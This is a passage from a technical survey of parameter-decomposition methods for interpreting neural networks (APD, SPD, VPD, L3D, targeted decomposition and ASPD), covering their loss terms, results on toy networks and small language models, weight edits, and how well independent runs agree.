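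A further penalty favours simple components. It raises each singular value of a component's matrices to a power between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With a power of 1/2, a matrix with one singular value of 4 has a penalty of 2, while a matrix with two singular values of 2 has a penalty of 2.83. The penalty therefore pushes components towards having low rank and using few layers.

The researchers tested APD on small networks for which they thought they knew the right answer. On the pentagon network, it found one component for each column of W. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.998 (where 1 means parallel), but were only 89% of the right length. In a version with 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. The researchers suspected that the simplicity penalty partly caused the shrinkage.

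The second network had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron contributed to several functions. APD started with 130 components, since some would drop out during training, and learned one for each function. The researchers tested these by removing half of the components at random. The output barely changed if they kept the component for the active input, but the error was large if they removed it. Some components also computed part of a second function, and this was more common in a third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

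APD did not scale to real models. A thousand components for the small language model of Braun and colleagues would require storing 67 billion numbers. APD also often needed extensive tuning to find the right answer, partly because researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance, which they could do for a toy network but not for a language model.

The gradient estimates were another weakness. Suppose an attention head chooses between two positions, and a component raises the first position's score from 0 to 10 while the second stays at 0. The first position then has an attention weight of 0.99995. The softmax is so flat there that the gradient predicts a drop in this weight of about 0.0005 if we remove the component, but the actual drop is 0.5.

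### SPD: rank-one pieces and random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set out to fix these problems with a method known as SPD. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in the SVD, each v is a read direction and each u is a write direction. But the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent features in superposition. A subcomponent of one of the small language model's MLP matrices takes 3,840 numbers to specify, compared with 67 million for a component of the whole network. Researchers can later form full components by grouping subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs.

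SPD replaces the gradient estimates with a learned prediction. For each subcomponent, a very small network predicts its causal importance g, a score from 0 to 1, from how strongly the input lies along the read direction. A score of 1 means that the subcomponent must stay as it is on this input, and a score of 0 means that we can remove all or part of it. To test the prediction, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

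m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.95, it removes at most 5%.

One part of the loss penalises high scores, and another penalises any change in the output when SPD randomly masks all the subcomponents at once. A score can therefore stay low only if randomly removing the subcomponent changes the output little. SPD also masks one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. It trains the subcomponents to sum to the original matrix.

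A part's causal importance can differ from the effect of ablating it alone. In the previous section's example of two duplicate parts, the output stays correct unless both are missing. At least one of them must have a causal importance score of 1, although removing only that one would do no harm. The definition doesn't determine which one, and the penalty on high scores favours marking only one. A decomposition can therefore omit a backup from its list of needed parts.

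On the toy networks with features in superposition, SPD recovered the right directions with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and lengths within about 3% of the correct ones. It avoids APD's shrinkage because it penalises the scores rather than the size of the weights. SPD also worked on a network where APD failed, a pentagon network with an extra layer that passes its two activations on unchanged. It found five subcomponents for W and two for the extra layer, although it had 20 available for each matrix, which is direct evidence against feature splitting in a very simple case.

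The results for the network with 100 functions show that a decomposition can look orderly and still reflect the method's settings. APD and SPD both found 100 pieces in the matrix leading into the neurons, one for each function. In the matrix leading out of them, APD also found about 100 pieces, while SPD found 50 that the network needs on every input, which together make up one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because the number of active components was badly chosen. But they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect, and SPD itself split the matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on high scores was too large. Braun and colleagues later traced most of that splitting to a technical flaw that allowed masks to fall below zero.

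SPD also worked on a three-layer version of this network, which was too deep for APD, but the result varied with the random starting values.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended SPD to attention. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. This requires an induction head. SPD recovered the expected circuit, with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix, and 11 in the second value matrix, which has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. The decomposed model's predictions matched the original's almost exactly, but its attention pattern in the first layer did not (a divergence of 0.385, against 0.002 in the second layer). Much of the difference may lie at positions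 that do not affect the answer, but it shows that two models can produce nearly the same outputs while differing internally.

Christensen and Smith also found that a decomposition can contain a circuit that the original network does not. If the decomposition covers only a few sentences, most subcomponents are unused, and training can turn them into a new and smaller circuit. To prevent this, they masked a random selection of layers at a time, so that the masked layers had to work with original ones.

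### VPD: worst-case ablations

Random ablations can miss failures that only an unusual combination of ablations would cause. Suppose 20 subcomponents do the same job, and the output is correct as long as at least one of them keeps more than a tenth of its strength. With random masks, the chance that all 20 fall below a tenth is 1 in 10²⁰. SPD could therefore score all of them as unneeded, even though removing them together would make the output wrong.

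Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Braun and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore also searches for the worst masks. It follows the gradient towards values of r that change the output more. The researchers report that without this step, the search could find permitted masks that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses.

VPD also keeps track of whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. The remainder Δ is the original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, so the total is always exact. The masked matrix is

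W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ.

The masks follow the same formula as in SPD, with a separate set for every token. The remainder, Δ, always has a causal importance of 0, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. This prevents a decomposition from hiding useful computation in Δ.

The loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, with r chosen to make it large | 0.5 |
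| Random reconstruction | The same divergence with r drawn at random | 0.5 |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Sum of gᵖ × log₂(1 + n), averaged over tokens, where n is the subcomponent's total gᵖ in the batch | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | Average squared entry of Δ | 10,000,000 |

The weight on the last term is large because the squared entries of Δ are tiny. If a typical entry is 0.0001, the term contributes 0.1 to the loss.

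### What the frequency penalty adds

A rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. One example is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0), followed by a ReLU. The input (3, 0) gives (3, 0), and the input (−3, 0) gives (0, 3), so positive inputs activate the first neuron and negative inputs the second. We can split the matrix into its two rows, and computing the output for either input then takes only one of them. Braun and colleagues noticed subcomponents in some of their decompositions that did one job for strongly positive inputs and another for strongly negative ones.

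The importance term does not favour splitting them. If each job comes up on four tokens, the combined subcomponent is needed eight times, and the two separate ones are needed four times each, which also makes eight. The frequency term is lower for the separate subcomponents. If we ignore the average over tokens, the penalty is 8 × log₂9 = 25.4 for the combined subcomponent and 2 × 4 × log₂5 = 18.6 for the separate ones.

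The researchers' theoretical reason for the logarithm is that a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error small. But they settled on the formula mainly by trial and error. They say they lack a general measure of how simple a component is, so they use low rank and infrequent use as stand-ins.

### One training step

For their small language model, the researchers decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After a short warm-up that only fits the sum to the original weights, each training step goes as follows:

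1. Run the original model on 64 passages of 512 tokens. Record its predictions and the activations entering each of the 24 matrices.
2. Feed these activations, 27,648 numbers per token, into a single transformer that predicts a causal importance for every subcomponent at every token. It sees the whole passage, so it can use later tokens as well as earlier ones.
3. Draw r at random, build the masked matrices, and use them in place of a random selection of the originals. Run the model and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
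4. Take the adversarial values of r left over from the previous step. Change them twice in the direction that increases the divergence, resetting any value outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit. The divergence after these changes enters the loss, and its gradient also supplies a third change to r.
5. Compute the importance, frequency and remainder terms, and add up all five.
6. Adjust the read directions, the write directions and the importance transformer to lower the total. The original model's weights never change.

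The exponent p falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 over the 400,000 steps. When p is 2, a score of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 before weighting, so subcomponents can share a function while training determines their directions. When p is 0.4, the same score adds a penalty of 0.40, which pushes small scores to zero.

Judging by its published dimensions, the importance transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training this transformer took about twice as much computation as training the language model. The amount of computation required has led to two kinds of variant, which the next section covers. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, by Vigouroux and Sharkey, proposes decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs, while Cao and colleagues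 draw on activations.

The importance transformer's size is also a concern, because a network that large could in principle supply part of the explanation itself by picking the right lookup-table entry for each input. The any-combination rule guards against this because a low score only permits a subcomponent's removal. The mask may still be 1, so the transformer can protect a subcomponent from removal but cannot switch it off.

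### When the search is too strong

An unlimited adversarial search would reject good decompositions too. Suppose a model has 1,000 subcomponents that an input does not use, but superposition makes each one shift a logit, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With all of them present, the shifts cancel. With random masks, the total shift is typically about 0.09. An adversarial search could remove exactly the negative ones, which would shift the logit by 5. Many of the 1,000 subcomponents would then count as needed, and the description of the input would become too long to be useful.

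Braun and colleagues want the search to find faults that affect many inputs, not noise specific to one. Such noise differs from input to input, so a choice of r that exploits it on one passage should not work on most others. When they evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the search use the same r for every passage in a batch. During training, they use a method that needs less compute, in which each place in the batch keeps its own r from one step to the next while the text in that place changes. Because r gets only three small changes per step before the text changes, the search has little opportunity to tune it to a particular passage. This method could get stuck on masks that no longer reveal any faults, so the evaluation starts from fresh values of r.

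Nobody knows how strong the search should be. The researchers suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people would carry out in practice. For example, deleting the subcomponents used for biology should leave the model unchanged on other subjects. This standard is reasonable for editing, but it makes mechanistic faithfulness a matter of degree, because a decomposition is faithful relative to a search of a certain strength. In the language model, a longer search still found damaging combinations.

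Using rank-one subcomponents also makes the test somewhat stricter than necessary. If two subcomponents belong to one mechanism, we would only remove them together, but VPD requires that either can be removed without the other whenever it scores both as unneeded. VPD groups subcomponents only after training, and grouping them during training could relax this requirement.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

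*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a test of which parameters act together that takes less compute. The method, L3D, picks two inputs at random and measures the distance between the model's outputs on them. It then computes the gradient of this distance with respect to the parameters, which shows how to change the weights to move the first output towards or away from the second. From many such gradients, it learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space, so that a few of them can rebuild any one gradient.

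On the pentagon network, L3D found five directions that almost exactly matched the five features. The rebuilt gradients had a 19% error, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features in so few dimensions. Moving the parameters along one direction mainly changed the output for one feature, and moving them far enough switched that feature off. The researchers also tried the method on a transformer and an image network, but describe those results as preliminary.

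L3D's directions show which changes to the weights would matter, but they do not have to add up to the trained parameters, so they do not show what the weights consist of. They also depend on gradients, which describe only the effects of small changes. In the example of two duplicate parts, the gradient with respect to each part's strength is zero, so L3D would miss both. SPD and VPD can detect that at least one of them is needed, because they test the network with both removed.

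## What parameter decomposition has found in language models

Researchers have to judge a decomposition of a language model by how well it reproduces the model's predictions and whether edits to it have the expected effects, because they don't have a known answer to check it against, as they do with a toy network.

### How much of the model VPD captures

In the 67-million-parameter, four-layer model of Braun and colleagues, VPD ended up using 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. The rest had an average causal importance below one in a million. An average token needs 205 subcomponents, which is about 2% of those in use and about nine for each of the 24 matrices, whose rank can be as high as 768.

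The researchers ran the model with different selections of subcomponents, always leaving out the remainder Δ, and measured the loss on held-back text. For comparison, they worked out how much of its own training the original model had needed to reach the same loss:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
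| Needed subcomponents, and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with a causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with a causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The subcomponents together almost match the original weights. Keeping only the needed ones lowers the typical probability of the correct token from 6.7% to 5.3%. The random masks do better than removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents, which suggests that these still help a little. Braun and colleagues could easily have improved the last two rows by training for them directly, but chose not to because a lookup table could also pass that test.

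The adversarial test gave worse results. The researchers searched for the most damaging permitted masks and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masks found after 160 and 320 steps made the model's predictions far worse than uniform guessing.

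The search had to use the same mask settings for 128 passages at once, so noise specific to one passage is unlikely to explain this. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not as robust as they would like. Its list of needed subcomponents is therefore reliable for ordinary ablations but not for every combination.

### Comparison with transcoders

The researchers compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP block, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once and measured how much the loss rose. VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active units. It also did so for a given number of active parameters, which matters because a rank-one subcomponent has more parameters than a per-layer transcoder feature.

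The comparison favours VPD, because it trains on the model's final predictions, whereas the transcoders had trained to match each layer's activations. The researchers therefore trained new transcoders on the final predictions. This required a choice about what each transcoder receives as input. It can be the original model's activations, or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. A third option is to replace only one block at a time. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

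| Decomposition | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors included | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one block at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Under matched objectives, VPD no longer has the lowest loss. The best transcoders achieve a lower loss when the test resembles their training, but they do much worse when the test changes. Braun and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors instead of each imitating its own block. VPD's loss barely changes between tests, which is better evidence of faithfulness than having the lowest loss on any one test.

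They also used a language model to judge whether a person could say what each unit responds to. In an intruder test, the judge sees several passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and has to pick out the odd one. With causal importances below 0.1 ignored, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions.

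The last comparison concerned feature splitting. The researchers ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. In every run, 6,500 to 7,000 of them were active at least once per million tokens, with similar accuracy and sparsity. In the transcoders, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

A second test of splitting is less convincing. It measured how often a unit in a small decomposition had several close matches (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a larger one. The rate was 57% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD subcomponents from different runs often fail to match at all, which would also keep the rate low.

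### Previous-token attention across several heads

Transcoders replace MLP blocks and cannot directly split up an attention layer, but VPD treats attention matrices like any others. In the small model, layer 1 (counting from 0) has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, which form only 720 pairs. Each pair adds its own term to an attention score:

contribution = (v_q·x) × (u_q·u_k) × (v_k·y).

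Here x is the residual stream at the current position and y is the residual stream at an earlier one. The pair's read directions are v_q and v_k, and its write directions are u_q and u_k. If v_q · x is 2, v_k · y is 3 and u_q · u_k is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

A write direction has 768 entries, 128 for each of the layer's six heads, so one pair can contribute to all six. If the dot product is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the same pair adds 3 to the first head's score and 1.2 to the second's. The model also rotates queries and keys according to position, so the dot product depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

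One of the layer's heads puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers studying single heads would probably call it the previous-token head. Braun and colleagues found that attention to the previous token mostly comes from one pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. The pair's query subcomponent is necessary on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. The two interact most strongly at short distances, both in the main head and in others.

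Ablating this query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while ablating any other query subcomponent had little effect. The subcomponent is also the largest in its matrix and takes part in other pairs, so this result alone is not decisive. However, subtracting only this pair's contribution on individual prompts also removed the attention to recent tokens, which links the behaviour to the pair.

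The heads seem to share a rule for which positions to attend to, but not for what to copy from them. The researchers compared the directions that the heads' output-value products read from and write to, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. The overlap between heads was mostly close to that of random matrices. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the heads carry different information forward.

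The importance of another query subcomponent depends on which key subcomponents are active. It responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but removing it usually changes little unless "it", "there" or "here" came before. Two key subcomponents respond to those words, and when neither is active, the query subcomponent has nothing to match. The match is crude, because a verb can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

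### Why "her" follows "The princess lost"

Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction. They kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new causal importances for this prompt in two ways. One required the prediction to hold with everything outside the set removed, and the other also required it to hold under random and adversarial masks.

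The looser requirement gave a set of six subcomponents that form two pathways:

1. Two subcomponents in the layer-0 MLP block process "princess". Two more, in the value and output matrices of layer 3, carry a signal for femaleness to the position of "lost".
2. Two subcomponents in the layer-2 MLP block respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

This explanation is easy to understand, and one of its predictions is correct. Removing the layer-3 output subcomponent from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The same six subcomponents also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". The adversarial test nevertheless shows that most of the computation is missing:

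| Subcomponents kept | All others removed | Random amounts of the others | Worst masks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The entries are probabilities of "her". Six subcomponents on their own give the word a higher probability than the whole model does, which is a warning sign. They promote "her" but do not suppress pathways that favour other words, which makes no difference when those pathways are removed. When the search leaves some of them in, the probability of "her" collapses. It also falls below 0.0005 for the set of 14 subcomponents learned with random masks alone.

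The set of 150 does much better, but the test favours it because the researchers selected it using the same kind of search, and that search took only four steps. Its probability still fell from 0.586 to 0.443, so it also leaves something out. The search covered a single prompt, so some of the 150 may be there only to counter noise.

For "The prince lost", which the model continues with "his", the same procedure kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the princess set, 95 reappeared at the same positions, including those that detect the verb but not those that carry femaleness. When a set of six subcomponents for the prince prompt was applied to the princess prompt, it predicted "his". This suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun unless a female signal overrides it.

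To trace these pathways, the researchers multiplied three numbers for each pair of subcomponents: the earlier one's activation, its causal importance, and the gradient of the later one's activation with respect to it. The gradient includes only the direct effect, not effects that pass through other subcomponents. The resulting numbers show roughly where information flows, but they aren't enough to compute the model's output. They also underestimate connections through an attention softmax whose output is already close to 0 or 1, which is the same weakness that gradients were dropped for in SPD.

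### Closing an angle bracket

Given "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. The set that survives adversarial masks has 158 subcomponents, and two of them, in the MLP blocks of layers 2 and 3, contribute most directly to the prediction. The researchers removed these two from the full model:

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Layer-3 subcomponent | 0.158 |
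| Layer-2 subcomponent | 0.243 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The separate drops are 0.389 and 0.304, and the joint drop is 0.501. By the formula from the first section, the interaction is −0.192. This could mean that the two subcomponents partly do the same work in sequence, but it could also arise because a probability cannot fall below zero, which prevents large separate drops from adding up fully. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32 and the joint drop is 3.22. The interaction is then only +0.03, so the two effects are almost additive on this scale.

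After the removal, the model shifted probability to other closing symbols such as ")". It still predicted a closing symbol, but no longer identified which kind of bracket to close. Removing the relevant attention outputs in layer 2 had a similar effect. The probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

The attention layers work partly in sequence. Layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket forward, using the previous-token pair and a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation. This information helps trigger a layer 2 query for opening symbols. When the researchers grouped subcomponents into larger components, one group combined one piece of layer 1's value matrix with two pieces of layer 2's value matrix. All three pieces respond mainly to left angle brackets, so the group is a rare example from this model of a parameter component that spans more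 than one layer.

The case also shows how an incomplete test can miss an important step. When Braun and colleagues deleted the layer-1 attention outputs from the 158-piece set and removed everything outside that set, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Deleting the same outputs from the full model lowered it to 0.015, so the adversarial result was accurate.

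### Editing emoticons

If a subcomponent carries out one operation, changing its write direction should change that operation and little else. Braun and colleagues tried this on a subcomponent in the layer-2 MLP block that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. If o is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

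W′ = W − uvᵀ − αovᵀ.

The second minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading, v·x, is negative on emoticons, so the product of the two negatives raises the logit of "o". A larger α makes the edit stronger.

The edit worked without training. To judge its side effects, the researchers compared it with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small trained additions to a weight matrix. They trained adapters on the same matrix to predict "o" after emoticon openings and leave other predictions unchanged. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on text in general more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did.

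Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the side effects as similarly low but acknowledges that a performance gap remains. The researchers also chose a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents, so other behaviours may be harder to edit. However, the adapters also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the emoticon subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples. They suggest that manual edits could be most useful where labelled examples are hard to get.

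### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

A full decomposition takes a great deal of computation even for a small model. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described a way to recover only the subcomponents that a model uses on chosen inputs, called the target. Running the usual method on the target alone does not work well, because the target inputs cover only some of the possible activation directions and leave a subcomponent unconstrained along the others. Removing that subcomponent then has unpredictable effects on other text.

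The targeted method therefore trains on two streams of text at once:

- On target text, the search can remove any part of the remainder Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the predictions by themselves.
- On general text, Δ always stays in. It contains everything the target does not use, and the method never splits it up.

The penalty on causal importance applies to both streams. This moves mechanisms that the target doesn't use into Δ and discourages the remaining subcomponents from interfering with other text. In a toy network that computes 100 functions, targeting three of them recovered exactly three subcomponents in the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps, compared with 2,500 for the full network.

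Vigouroux and Sharkey then targeted CSS, the language that controls how web pages look, in the four-layer model of Braun and colleagues. The run used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2 and the model tended to repeat a single token, such as "the" in English text.

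Deleting all 1,638 subcomponents from the original model would damage other abilities, because many of them also help with other text. The researchers instead picked out subcomponents that were rarely active outside CSS, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting such subcomponents individually worsened predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages almost unchanged.

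The most demanding test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embedding table. The model had memorised the endings of two common Python lines, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". A decomposition targeting these lines produced 248 subcomponents. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one line stopped the model from predicting that line's ending, with a divergence below 0.01 on other text.

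The researchers also swapped the two endings. They chose one pair of subcomponents in an attention value matrix and another in an MLP matrix, each with one subcomponent specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. They exchanged the write directions within each pair, rescaled them and left the read directions alone. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other tokens, the divergence was below 0.1.

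The swap's success is strong evidence that the subcomponents' read and write directions match what the model does. Training had not optimised the subcomponents for this swap, and the researchers tried it only on these two pairs, so they did not select a success from many attempts. However, short memorised phrases are easy to isolate, and broader knowledge may not have such clear boundaries.

Two results suggest that targeted decompositions are reproducible. Two runs that targeted the numpy and pandas phrases together in the four-layer model, starting from different random values, gave closely matching read directions. Write directions in the query and key matrices matched less closely. The researchers also targeted each phrase alone. Of the 77 subcomponents from the joint run, 18 matched only the numpy run, 19 matched only the pandas run, 32 seemed to serve both phrases, and eight had no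 strong match.

A narrow target can also hide distinctions between mechanisms. The same two phrases activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, far more than 77. If two subcomponents of a matrix always read 2 and 3 on the target text, their combined output is always 2u₁ + 3u₂, so a single rank-one piece can replace them. Only text on which the two readings vary separately would show that there are two mechanisms.

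A decomposition can also leave out backups. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents whose removal damages the extracted circuit but not the full model, a sign that something else in the full model can replace them. They found some in the CSS decomposition but none for the numpy and pandas phrases. Anyone using a targeted decomposition to erase knowledge would therefore need to check that no backup copy remains.

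### Using activations to decompose larger models

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD) and tested it on models of up to eight billion parameters. VPD has to work out a subcomponent's role largely from changes in the final predictions, which may be many layers away. ASPD uses information from close to the matrix it is splitting:

1. An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder reads the residual stream and selects about 32 active features per token.
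2. Each feature switches one rank-one subcomponent on or off.
3. Training requires the active subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's own output.
4. It also requires the features to reconstruct the residual stream, so that each one represents something the model encodes.

In symbols, the third step asks that the sum of (v_c·x)u_c over the active subcomponents should be close to Wx.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and with a transcoder whose encoder and decoder they interpreted as read and write directions. They used an intruder test with five passages, so random guessing would score 0.20:

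| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, counting only importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

Filtering out low importances, as Braun and colleagues had done, improved VPD's score on GPT-2 but left it near chance on the larger models. VPD's subcomponents on Gemma were also repetitive. For any two subcomponents, an average of 44% of the distinct tokens that activated either one activated both, compared with 3% for ASPD.

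These results are a serious warning about scaling VPD, but they don't show that it fails on large models in general. The comparison covers one matrix per model, and the type of matrix changes along with model size, from an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 to an MLP output matrix in Gemma and an attention output matrix in Qwen. Cao and colleagues also trained the VPD decompositions themselves. They gave the penalty on causal importance the same weight in all three models, although Braun and colleagues say this weight is one of the most sensitive settings and often needs tuning.

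Cao and colleagues also allowed 24,576 subcomponents for GPT-2's matrix, eight times as many as Braun and colleagues had used for a matrix of the same shape. The original advice was to stay within about a factor of two of the number needed, so VPD may not have had its best settings. But Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting the penalty automatically during training, and VPD still did poorly on both large models. Adding ASPD's local training signal raised VPD's filtered scores to 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen, still well below ASPD's.

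More fundamentally, ASPD drops two of VPD's requirements. Its subcomponents don't have to sum to the original matrix, and its training doesn't test whether any combination of inactive subcomponents can be removed without changing the output. Suppose a matrix is the single number 2. ASPD could use one subcomponent of 2 for positive inputs and another of 2 for negative inputs. Each gives the right output when it is active, but they sum to 4. Subtracting the first from the matrix leaves 0, which also destroys the output for negative inputs.

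The intruder test cannot detect this problem. A lookup table with a separate piece for every topic would score very well, because each piece would respond to a coherent set of passages. When Cao and colleagues added random ablations to the transcoder's training, its GPT-2 score fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The drop could mean that the ablation requirement harms interpretability, or that some of the interpretable pieces were not separate mechanisms in the weights. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement prevents feature splitting by design, and leave how to include it to future work.

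They tested edits to the weights by choosing a feature of the matrix's output, using a separately trained sparse autoencoder, and subtracting the subcomponents that affected it most. On Qwen, 5.3% of the total change fell on the target feature for ASPD, 6.7 times the share for randomly chosen ASPD subcomponents. For VPD, the share was 2.0% and the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance. With both methods, almost all of the change fell on other features.

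Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small at once, into 442,368 subcomponents. They used these to study how the model completes a sentence with the right one of two names. To find connections between subcomponents, they scored pairs by how well one's write direction matched the other's read direction, and how strongly the first was active when the second was. This recovered several known steps in how the model does the task, including detecting repeated names. In a head that helps the model avoid repeating a name, deleting one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent suppressed the expected attention pattern.

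The name task is a useful check on the method because other researchers had already identified the heads involved. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover unknown mechanisms, because Cao and colleagues knew which steps to look for and worked mainly from one prompt.

### Do different runs find the same subcomponents?

If a network had one correct decomposition and VPD found it, runs from different random starting values should give the same subcomponents. Braun and colleagues trained five full decompositions that differed only in these values. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar one in another and averaged the cosine similarities:

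| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.61 |

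VPD's figures are far above those for untrained directions, but a similarity of 0.5 means two directions are 60 degrees apart. Agreement is lower for whole subcomponents, averaging 0.28, because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their read and write directions.

Two runs can have low similarity even when they recover the same mechanism. For example, if a layer passes on two coordinates unchanged, one run might split it into pieces that read along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another into pieces that read along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both pairs add up to the same matrix, but the highest similarity is only 0.71 between their read directions and 0.5 between whole pieces.

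If this were the main cause, grouping subcomponents into larger components should remove most of the disagreement, but the grouped components had a similarity of only 0.32. The grouping may be partly responsible, since the researchers did not tune it carefully. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest further causes, including incomplete training and drift, in which the directions used to match queries with keys shift together. Adversarial masks should prevent such drift, but the weaker agreement in the query and key matrices suggests that some drift remains.

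Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a decomposition is correct. The transcoders trained layer by layer agreed best, but they also split features as their size grew. Braun and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They argue that neural networks are so degenerate that many different sets of components could be equally faithful.

If they are right, an individual subcomponent is one valid way to describe part of the network, and it matters more whether different runs support the same predictions about ablations and edits. The analyses of "her" and the closing bracket come from a single decomposition, so they don't show whether another run would yield the same pathways.

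## Using joint-parameter analysis in systematic tests

The numpy swap was persuasive because it could have failed. A systematic test starts with a claim precise enough to be false, a defined range of cases, a way to search that range, and a result that would refute the claim. For example, the claim could be that on strings of up to 40 tokens with four bracket types, the model ranks the right closing bracket first at least 95% of the time. This specifies both the range and the failing result, whereas "the model understands brackets" is too vague to refute. The tester then only has to choose how to search, such as by trying every string, drawing strings at random, or using an optimiser to look for failures.

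The range is easy to get wrong. Levine describes a hypothetical tool for proving inequalities that does well on examples withheld from training, but only because they reuse the standard forms and substitutions of the training examples. None of the withheld examples was of a new kind.

### What input-output tests miss

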